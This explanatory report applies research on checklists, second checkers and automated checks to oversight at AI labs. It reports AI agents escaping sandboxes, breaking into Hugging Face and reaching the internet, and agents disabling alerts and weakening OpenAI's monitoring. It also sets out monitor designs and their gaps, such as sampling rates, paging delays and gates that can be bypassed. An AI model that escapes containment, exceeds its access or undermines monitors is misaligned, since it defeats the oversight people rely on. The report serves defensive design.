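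None of this evidence comes from AI companies. The hospital studies mostly compare outcomes before and after a checklist was introduced, the cockpit figures are one observer's counts, and the nuclear industry's probabilities for second checkers are largely expert estimates. The controlled evidence comes from a randomised trial of the surgical checklist and from experiments on whether people try less hard when they share a task.

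### The surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals adopted a 19-item World Health Organization checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals were in cities such as Toronto and Manila and in one rural district of Tanzania. Staff had to stop and confirm the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient left the operating room.

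The researchers recorded whether teams carried out six particular steps, which makes this one of the few checklist studies to measure omissions directly:

| Step | Missing before | Missing after |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud | 46% | 8% |
| Give antibiotics within the hour before the first cut | 44% | 17% |
| Assess the patient's airway | 36% | 23% |
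| Count the sponges at the end | 15% | 5% |
| Use a monitor for blood oxygen | 6% | 3% |
| Place enough drip lines when expecting heavy bleeding | 42% | 37% (possibly chance) |
| At least one of the six | 66% | 43% |

The step that improved most is done aloud, so a team completes it just by reading out the checklist. Only two of the eight hospitals had previously made a practice of this step. Many of the earlier omissions were therefore not lapses, because nobody had planned to do the step. Three hospitals also moved the giving of antibiotics from the wards to the operating room, so the improvement in that step can't all be attributed to the checklist.

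Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. But complications also fell, from 11.6% to 7.0%, at one hospital where omissions did not, since teams there did all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study.

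### Why Ontario gained so little

Hospitals in the Canadian province of Ontario adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the government prepared to publish how often each hospital used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals over three months before adoption and three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

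The Ontario study shows that requiring hospitals to use a checklist did little for patients, but it did not measure how often staff omitted steps. Staff may have skipped fewer steps, with little effect because those steps seldom mattered, or they may have ticked the boxes and worked as before.

Ontario had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate Haynes's hospitals reached with it, partly because 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. At Haynes's four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could also have been due to chance. In a reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) point out that many items on the list had been standard practice in North America for years.

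Ontario's hospitals may also have used the checklist less than they reported, which was in at least 98% of operations after the first few months. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of studies from many hospitals, found that teams started the list in more than 90% of operations but completed its final part less than half the time. The final part comes when the operation is over and people are leaving, much as people leave a photocopier with the last original still inside.

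The hospitals in the two studies also introduced the checklist differently. Each hospital in Haynes's study had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and received feedback on its own weak points before it began using the checklist. Ontario did not require team training, although nearly all the hospitals there ran some educational programme of their own.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who co-wrote the 2009 study, also thought that the Ontario study might have covered too few operations, too few complex cases and too short a period, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The challenge of change*. The study included enough operations to detect a halving of the odds of death, but it could have missed a modest benefit, since its results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in those odds to a 3% rise. The observed difference, if real, amounts to about 60 lives in three months.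 Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

Urbach and colleagues think that the earlier studies exaggerated the benefit. They argue that before-and-after comparisons are prone to bias. For example, if researchers count only patients with a completed checklist, they leave out many emergencies, when staff tend to skip the checklist and patients are most likely to die. That bias should not apply to Haynes's study, which enrolled consecutive patients whether or not staff completed the checklist. But before-and-after comparisons are still prone to bias in general, and Urbach's own study was one too.

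A year later, Haugen and colleagues (2015) published a randomised trial in which two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one surgical specialty at a time, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. These studies suggest that a checklist helps when people often omit its steps and the team actually uses it. An AI company that orders every team to attach a completed list to each test run should expect a result closer to Ontario's.

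### How pilots misuse checklists

Pilots have used checklists for far longer than surgeons, and under much stricter rules. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) covers 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every deviation from written procedure, however small. He counted 899, about 15 a flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring (watching the plane and the other pilot), and the rest involved operating the plane.

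The 194 checklist problems were of six kinds:

| What the crew did | Times |
|---|---|
| Used the list to do the steps, instead of to check them afterwards | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item, or answered it incompletely or in the wrong words | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Went through it from memory | 17 |
| Did not start it when they should have | 13 |

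The most common problem is that people use a checklist in place of the procedure it is meant to check. Pilots are supposed to set the controls in a fixed order from memory, then use a short list to check the most important ones again. If they go straight to the list, they check those items only once and may omit everything that is not on it. At one airline, this meant omitting a scan of the flight instruments for failure warnings. An engineer who uses a sandbox checklist as instructions for setting up the sandbox also loses the second check, and the completed list looks the same either way.

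Pilots who answered without looking may have been relying on a memory of having just set the control, which is easy to confuse with memories of setting it on earlier flights. Others may have looked but seen the setting they expected instead of the actual one. Some crews guarded against this simply, such as one first officer who pointed at each switch as he named it, which made both pilots look at it.

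One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated from procedure on well under 1% of opportunities. In the 31 flights they analysed in detail, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test how reliable the counts were, and he usually couldn't tell whether an omission was accidental or deliberate.

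Crews corrected only 18% of the problems. They corrected 35% of the errors in operating the plane but only 6% of the failures in monitoring. When a pilot omitted a required cross-check, the crew corrected it in only one of 113 cases. A wrongly set switch often has an effect that someone notices, but failing to verify a correctly set switch has no obvious effect.

Rank probably mattered as well. Captains corrected 28% of the problems when the first officer was flying, while first officers corrected 12% when the captain was. The first officers may have noticed fewer problems, or noticed them and kept quiet. A company that asks a junior engineer to check a senior engineer's work could have the same difficulty.

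### A second checker for the Friday review

Suppose a colleague checks late every Friday afternoon whether the engineer has read the week's transcripts, and reads them if not. The team then misses a review only if both people forget. The second check helps less if the colleague tends to forget in the same weeks as the engineer.

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes a method for estimating how often people make such errors, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The handbook gives a 1% chance that plant staff will omit a scheduled task due weekly or less often. For a single item in a long written procedure, it gives a 0.3% chance of omission if staff tick off each item properly and 1% if the procedure has no place for ticks. It also estimates that people fail to use a checklist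 properly half the time, and Berman's observations make that estimate more plausible.

If an engineer working alone has a 1% chance of forgetting each Friday review, they would miss 0.52 of 52 reviews a year, or about one every two years. THERP accounts for a second person by using five levels of dependence between the two people. In the formulas, N is the second person's chance of forgetting if it is independent of whether the first person forgets. Each formula gives the chance that the second person forgets when the first already has.

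| Dependence | Chance that the second person also forgets | With N = 1% | Expected misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 0.005 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.08 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.26 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.52 |

Each formula is a weighted average of 1 and N. Under high dependence, there is a one-half chance that whatever made the engineer forget also makes the colleague forget. Otherwise the colleague acts independently and forgets with probability N, so the result is ½ × 1 + ½ × N. The weight on 1 is one-twentieth under low dependence and one-seventh under moderate dependence.

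An independent second checker would reduce the misses to about one in 190 years, and a highly dependent one to about one in four years. Two people on the same team could easily be highly dependent, because they share a release deadline and public holidays, and may both lose the calendar entry if it disappears.

These numbers are uncertain because Swain and Guttmann had few measurements of human error and relied heavily on their own judgement, including for the weights in the dependence formulas. They state that the true value of their 1% estimate could be five times higher or lower, which gives 0.1 to 2.6 missed reviews a year for the engineer alone. Their estimates were also for nuclear plant staff with written procedures and regular inspections, so an AI team might do worse.

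The assumption that the second person forgets only 1% of the time is also optimistic. For someone checking another person's routine work with written materials, the handbook gives a 10% chance of missing an error. At that rate, an independent colleague would leave 0.05 misses a year, ten times as many as at 1%, while a highly dependent one would leave 0.29 instead of 0.26. A team with highly dependent checkers would therefore gain little by finding a more careful second person and much more by making the two less dependent.

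As a rough comparison, pilots on Berman's flights failed to call for a checklist on 13 occasions, and on ten of these the other pilot suggested it. The second pilot therefore also failed 23% of the time, which is between the rates expected for moderate and high dependence. With only 13 cases, the true figure could be from about 5% to 54%. Pilots also sit side by side and can hear that the other hasn't called for the checklist, whereas a colleague in another office would have to look at a log to notice a missed check.

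### Why two people are rarely independent

A second check by the same people may add very little. Dismukes and Berman describe a Helios Airways flight in 2005 on which someone, apparently in maintenance, had left the switch for cabin pressure on manual. The pilots missed this during their preparations, on the checklist before starting the engines, and on the checklist after take-off. Each time, they probably expected to find the switch in its usual position. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

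People also make less effort when they believe others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) had students shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Students made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% as much when they believed five others were.

Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of many kinds of task and found that, on average, people had a moderate tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. The effect was smaller when people thought the task was meaningful or believed that someone could evaluate their own contribution. In a 1981 experiment by Latané's group, students who thought the researchers could measure each person's noise shouted as loudly in a group as alone. Shouting is very different from reading transcripts,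 but these results suggest that two people reviewing a transcript should each record their findings under their own name, because a joint signature would hide who did what.

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine, but these double checks are seldom independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required a double check. A second nurse checked more than 90% of these doses but worked independently on only 36, or 1%. Usually the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. For these medicines, the researchers found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors. However, the study was observational, and nearly every dose had a double check of some kind, which left few unchecked doses for comparison.

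AI companies may be building the same weakness into code review. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a 2026 analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. According to the analysis, when an AI agent submits code with its own account of what it did and why, the human reviewer reads the account and tends to accept the agent's stated intention. Reviewers could read the code first and work out what it does before they open the agent's explanation. This would take longer, and reviewers with a backlog may not do it unless the review tool hides the explanation at first.

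It takes little effort to make a second checker for the Friday review more independent. The colleague should start from the schedule of checks due, not from the engineer's message that everything is done. A colleague with a different release date is a better choice because they are less likely to be overwhelmed in the same week. To test the quality of the review, the colleague can read a few of the same transcripts before seeing the engineer's notes. The two still won't be fully independent, since they probably learned what a suspicious transcript looks like from the same colleagues.

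### What happens when a check is late

Even a good second checker will sometimes discover that a review is already overdue, and the team then needs a rule for what to do. US nuclear plants have had detailed rules on this for decades. Each plant's licence lists the safety equipment that must be in working order and how often staff must test it. The NRC calls these surveillance tests, and its standard licence terms treat a late one as follows:

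- Permitted extension. Staff may exceed the interval between tests by up to 25%. A weekly test has 42 hours of grace and a 92-day test has 23 days. The NRC intends this for awkward moments, such as unsuitable plant conditions, and does not want plants to use it routinely to lengthen the interval.

- Action on discovery. If staff find that they have missed even the extended deadline, they don't have to treat the equipment as broken straight away. From the moment of discovery, they have 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to do the test. If they need more than 24 hours, they must evaluate and manage the risk of waiting. If they run out of time or the equipment fails the test, they must immediately declare that it does not meet the licence terms and take the prescribed action, which can include shutting down the reactor.

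- Reporting duty. A plant normally has 60 days to report to the NRC that it operated in a way its licence terms prohibit. A late test is exempt if staff have since done it and found that the equipment could do its job.

Nuclear plants once had to treat equipment as out of order as soon as they discovered a missed test. In 1987 the NRC proposed allowing a 24-hour delay, reasoning that the great majority of tests find the equipment working and that a hurried shutdown has its own risks. It later allowed a longer delay, on the condition that plants evaluate the risk.

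Under these rules, an engineer whose review was due at 4 pm on Friday could finish it as late as 10 am on Sunday without it counting as missed. If a colleague found on Wednesday that nobody had done the review, the team would have until the following Wednesday to do it, but would have to evaluate the risk if they delayed it past Thursday. Anthropic's evaluations in 2024, which finished three days after a three-month interval ended, would have been well within the 25% allowance.

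The extension is probably the most useful part for an AI team, because it removes the incentive to rush a test to meet a date. The generous delay after discovery is harder to justify. Nuclear regulators could rely on years of results showing that late tests usually find working equipment, and AI developers have no comparable published record. Transcripts also describe events that have already happened, so if an agent attacked a real company on Tuesday, delaying the review by another week gives the damage another week to spread. For transcript reviews, a team might set a limit of one working day after discovering the omission and pause the agent if it can't meet that limit.

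The reporting exemption makes sense for a regulator that doesn't want a report on every harmless delay, but an organisation should still log these delays itself, since they are the best warning of a harmful one. Like every other rule about late checks, these rules start the time limit for action only when somebody discovers the omission, so if nobody looks at the schedule, a test can stay missed for months without anyone having to act.

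### Checks with no named owner

Someone has to be responsible for the schedule as well as for each check on it. For several important duties at AI developers, outsiders can't tell who that is. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers put together a picture of a typical developer from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and examined it with three methods for finding hazards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. As Help Net Security reports, they found no publicly named person or team for several duties:

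- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- keeping the rules on who has access to a model up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from a model's internal use and filing the quarterly summaries.

California's SB 53 requires the assessments and the summaries, so a developer could have a legal deadline with no publicly identified person responsible for meeting it. The researchers also found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no named role that can withdraw the approval. The public documents don't make clear who should act if the audit goes badly or never finishes.

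The analysis covers only what developers have published about how their oversight should work. Someone inside each company may know that the quarterly summary is their job, even if no public document assigns it. The researchers also combined three companies into one, so their findings don't show that any particular company has a gap. Companies have reasonable grounds for not naming individuals, who could become targets for harassment or hacking, but these grounds apply less to publishing a job title.

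The researchers propose that developers publish summary or redacted indicators and give the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. An auditor could find out in an afternoon whether each scheduled check has an owner by asking the company who is responsible for it, and then separately asking those people which checks they are responsible for. If the company lists a check but nobody claims it, the check has no owner in practice. The auditor should also ask who takes over when the owner is on holiday, because even a check with a careful owner will be missed during holidays if there is no deputy.

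## When does it help to let software run or enforce the check?

Software is most useful for checks with an exact pass condition, such as whether a sandbox has a route to the internet. It can run the check even when staff are on holiday or busy with other work, and it can stop the work if nobody has done the check. It is less useful for reading transcripts, because it can show them to an engineer but can't make the engineer read them carefully. Software that runs a check can also break, and may stay broken for months before anyone notices.

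The evidence for having software run or enforce the check is thinner than for reminders or checklists. Most of it comes from AI companies' descriptions of their own new systems. The rest comes from a 1983 argument about people who supervise automatic machinery and from official investigations of one large data breach.

### Four designs

Suppose a team runs cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes and must confirm that no sandbox has a route to the real internet. Software can help in four ways.

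A scheduled job runs the check without anyone having to remember it. For example, at 2 am every night, a program can try to reach an outside address from inside each sandbox, record the result, and message the owner if the connection succeeds. But it tests only the sandboxes on its list, and if an engineer changes one at 9 am, the change goes untested until the following night.

A gate is a technical block that stops work until there is a record of the check. When an engineer starts an evaluation, the launch program looks for a record that the sandbox has passed the test in its current configuration. If there is none, the evaluation doesn't start until the engineer runs the test and the sandbox passes. The record has to match the current configuration because someone may have changed the sandbox since it last passed. A gate stops people who forgot the check as well as people who would rather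 skip it, but it acts only at the start, and only on work that goes through the launch program.

A permission that expires unless renewed covers work that is already running. For example, a team can give each evaluation a digital key that works for 24 hours and require passing the check again to renew it. If nobody renews the key, the model stops producing output. With only a gate at the start, one check could cover a run that lasts for weeks. The expiry date offers no protection if someone writes a script that renews every key each night regardless of the test result.

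A heartbeat signal shows when a monitor has stopped working. Without one, a lack of alerts could mean either that there was nothing to report or that the monitor had failed. For example, a program that monitors network traffic during an evaluation can send a short message every hour to a separate program on another machine. Each message restarts a countdown, and if the countdown runs out, the second program alerts a person.

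The team must choose how many missing messages should set off the alarm. If 1% of hourly messages get lost by chance, an alarm after a single missing message would go off falsely about 88 times a year. An alarm after three in a row would go off falsely less than once a century. The second figure assumes that losses are independent, but real network faults often last for hours. Waiting for three missing messages also means that a dead monitor goes unnoticed for about three hours instead of one.

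A monitor can also be running but reading the wrong traffic, so the hourly message should include some evidence of what it did, such as the amount of traffic it read. It is better still for the team to send a harmless but forbidden request every hour and have the monitor report catching it. This test could also have exposed Anthropic's inactive contractor classifiers.

### What Anthropic changed

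After disclosing its models' break-ins in July 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. It says it does the same. Before a series of runs, testers should also tell the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They should supervise this test closely and ideally run it inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

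These commitments depend on people to carry them out. Anthropic doesn't describe a launch program that would block an unverified evaluation, so an engineer at a partner company could still forget to do the verification.

Anthropic's new classifier doesn't depend on anyone remembering to check. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Someone then has to decide whether to restart the task, so it stays stopped if the person on duty is busy, asleep or unsure. By contrast, OpenAI's run on 27 June could continue unless the company's responders decided to stop it.

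After the April freeze, Anthropic required a second review of repaired training environments, which was also a gate. A gate like this blocks an environment that nobody has reviewed, but it doesn't block one whose reviewer wrongly dismissed a flag.

### Fifteen minutes, then three

OpenAI now acknowledges that its monitors for misbehaviour were not running during the July evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It has since expanded them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system with several layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains what each does. Small classifiers scan patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs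 the events. For sensitive work, a further stage then compares the transcript with network logs before the system alerts a person.

OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the small classifiers pass as harmless, which tests the classifiers with little extra review. If the classifiers had a blind spot and missed 20 bad transcripts, the sample would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. If they missed only one, the sample would include it just 5% of the time, so this method is much better at finding a persistent fault than a rare event. Training runs of the most advanced models go straight to the AI reviewer.

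In September an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

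Eighteen minutes is a large improvement on the summer, when 22 days passed between the first alert and the decisive response. But this is one incident, and the company chose to publicise it. The figure is also the time until the review began, and the model had already been on the internet by then.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through the expanded system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the real break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders enough time to interrupt the agents.

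That is weaker evidence than the September case. OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident and already knew what the agents had done, so a good result was likely and shows little about how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, and no outside group has published a validation. Anthropic's finding that its newer blocking monitors would have caught its own incidents has the same weakness. A replay also doesn't test how people judge an alert, and in June people misjudged an accurate one.

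The alert might also have taken a while to reach anyone. OpenAI says it can't page staff around the clock for everything because of false alarms. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work, apparently including evaluations like the one in July, reach people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex, the company's programming agent. An alert at 6 pm on a Friday could wait until 9 am on Monday, a delay of 63 hours, which is about twice as long as the warning in the replay.

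An automatic pause would close this gap. In August, OpenAI said unresolved issues would pause the work automatically. Some critical alerts can now trigger a pause, but at the end of October the company was still working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody cleared a critical alert within 30 minutes. Of the measures OpenAI has described, this safeguard is the closest to a permission that expires unless a person renews it.

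METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tested the older version of the monitoring for three weeks in the summer and found that it had not reviewed some of the traffic it was supposed to cover. A heartbeat would not have revealed this gap, because the monitor was running. Someone had to compare the reviewed traffic with the total. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood reported.

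In August, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said in Mint's *When AI goes rogue* that the company's measures were "by no means sufficient" because the models were improving so fast.

### A gate on every request

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which combines a gate with a permission that the company can withdraw. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the steps:

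1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software confirms with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered the job to stop, the model produces nothing more for it.

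OpenAI put the control where models produce their output because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs and could easily leave out a safety check. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests.

If Control Room fails, no job gets any output, which engineers call failing closed. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule applied first to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside the system. Without that search, a job that never registered would bypass the gate.

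Control Room can stop a job quickly, but someone or something still has to decide to stop it. A job keeps its permission by default, and the published accounts mention no expiry date for a safety case, so a job could apparently run for months on an old approval. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has stopped jobs, or how many stops were false alarms.

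### Equifax's blind inspection device

In 2017, intruders stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Official reports published in 2018 by the US Government Accountability Office and the House of Representatives' oversight committee both describe automatic checks that failed without anyone noticing.

In March 2017, Equifax staff emailed more than 400 colleagues, telling them to fix a flaw in some widely used web software within 48 hours. The mailing list was out of date, and the people responsible for the vulnerable system didn't get the email. About a week later, an automatic scan for systems that still had the flaw missed this one. Because the scan had run as planned, a log of completed checks would not have shown a problem.

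The intruders got in that May and stayed for about two and a half months. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic that could have revealed them, but it wasn't working because its digital certificate had expired. The Accountability Office says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, while the House committee says the device had been inactive for 19 months. When staff renewed the certificate in July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately. The committee also found that at least 324 of the company's certificates had expired, 79 of them on devices that monitored highly important systems.

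At Equifax, traffic inspection depended on a certificate, a permission that expires unless renewed. When the certificate expired, the inspection stopped but the traffic continued, which engineers call failing open. If the traffic had stopped too, customers would have complained and someone would probably have renewed the certificate that day. A team that sets an expiry date should therefore make sure the risky work stops when the date passes.

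The Equifax case also shows how software can do worse than a forgetful person. A person who forgets one Friday's check will probably remember the next, but broken software misses every check until somebody notices. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer forgets 1% of weekly checks, the estimate in Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook, or about 0.52 a year. A scheduled job that breaks once in five years and stays broken for ten months misses about 43 checks in a row, an average of 8.6 a year. It misses fewer checks than the engineer only if someone repairs it before it misses a third. With a heartbeat that leads to a repair within the week, the average falls to about 0.2 a year at most.

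The monitored system may also interfere with the monitor. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during two coding tasks. The program that checks for the heartbeat should therefore run on a system the agents have no permission to change.

### Bainbridge's argument

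The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the best-known objection to automating such work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but can automate only what they can specify. They leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

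People are poorly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over when it fails. When very little happens, their attention fades after about half an hour, according to research that Bainbridge cited. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has gone wrong, but the better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training.

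She also saw problems with two remedies. If an alarm monitors the automatic system, somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The silent take-off warning on Northwest 255 is an example. If operators have to keep a log, they can write the numbers down without taking them in.

Bainbridge argued this without measuring it, but the argument fits OpenAI's new system well. Software deals with the easy cases before any reach a person. The responder may have to make sense of thousands of actions by several agents in the middle of the night, after months of reading few ordinary transcripts. Starting within three minutes is impressive, but the responder may still be slow to understand the case.

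Her argument still isn't a reason to return to manual checks. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic searched in July would need 4,700 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. Software also makes the same simple check every time, even right before a release.

AI developers also have an advantage over the operators Bainbridge described, who might have to take control of a chemical plant within minutes. Software can usually stop an evaluation or training run safely at any point, giving people time to read the evidence before they make the difficult decision. But stopping doesn't undo what an agent has already done to someone else's computers. A model that customers depend on is also harder to stop, and frequent unnecessary stops would give staff a reason to loosen the settings.

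The remaining problem is keeping responders in practice. A company could have them rehearse on old incidents and read some ordinary transcripts every week so that they know what normal behaviour looks like. This takes up time that the automation was supposed to save them, and managers may be tempted to drop it after a few months without an incident.

### Which checks still need a person

Software can take over a check if competent people can agree in advance on exactly what counts as a pass. It can test whether a sandbox is sealed, whether logging is on, whether a classifier blocks a forbidden question, and whether the team ran its evaluations on the version it is about to release. People do these checks no better than software and are more likely to miss them.

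People still have to judge whether an unfamiliar behaviour is dangerous, whether a flag is a false alarm, whether a risk is acceptable and whether to restart a stopped run. They also have to decide what the software should check. A program can confirm that it has searched every transcript on a list, but the list may be incomplete, as Anthropic's was in July.

AI models are making this division less clear because they can now read transcripts and assess them. Someone still has to find out how often those assessments are wrong. For example, some of Anthropic's monitors classified one of its three incidents as harmless.

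A gate can also ensure that people use their judgement before work continues. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it can advance from research to internal use and from there to public release. The company admits that its new requirements slow releases. The gate can guarantee that the review takes place, but the quality of the review depends on the reviewers and on how free they are to say no.

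### The four designs on a Friday

The Friday transcript review needs judgement, so software can't replace the engineer. It can do the mechanical parts and make an omission obvious:

| Design | How it would work | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | At 1:55 pm on Friday, a program draws 90 transcripts from the week's run and opens them in the engineer's viewer | Forgetting to draw the sample, or drawing last week's | The engineer may not read them |
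| Gate | The agent's next weekly run can't start until the log contains a finished review | Starting another week with the last one unread | The engineer can log a review without doing it; an agent that runs continuously never reaches the gate |
| Expiring permission | The agent's access to its tools ends at noon on Monday unless someone has logged Friday's review | An agent running for weeks unread, even if the engineer has left the company | Renewal from habit; up to three more days of unread work |
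| Heartbeat signal | The sampling program reports the number and dates of the transcripts to a separate program, which alerts a colleague if no report arrives by 2:15 pm | A broken sampling program that nobody notices | Whether the sample came from a complete list, and whether anyone read it |

The scheduled job and the heartbeat are the obvious place to start because they take little effort to set up and don't stop anyone's work. The expiring permission is worth the extra effort for an agent that could do serious harm. It would also expose a check that nobody is responsible for, because when the agent stops on Monday, the people who use it will ask why. Setting the expiry for noon on Monday gives a deputy the morning to do a review that the engineer missed. A Sunday expiry would let less unread work build up, but the agent might stop when nobody was there to renew its access.

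The gate is the easiest of the four to get around, since the engineer can open it with a tick. The team could make this harder by hiding planted transcripts in the sample and opening the gate only when the engineer has found enough of them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a full reading finds 80% of problems and a skim finds 30%. If there are ten planted transcripts and the engineer must find six, a full reading would pass about 97% of the time and a skim about 5%. A careful engineer would still fail once or twice a year and have to read the sample again. The team should also vary the number of planted transcripts, or the engineer may learn to stop reading after finding the sixth.

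Each stop also needs an emergency override, because the agent will eventually be doing something urgent when its access ends. Someone other than the engineer should have to approve the override, and it should expire after a day. Without an override, people will probably work around the stop without leaving a record.
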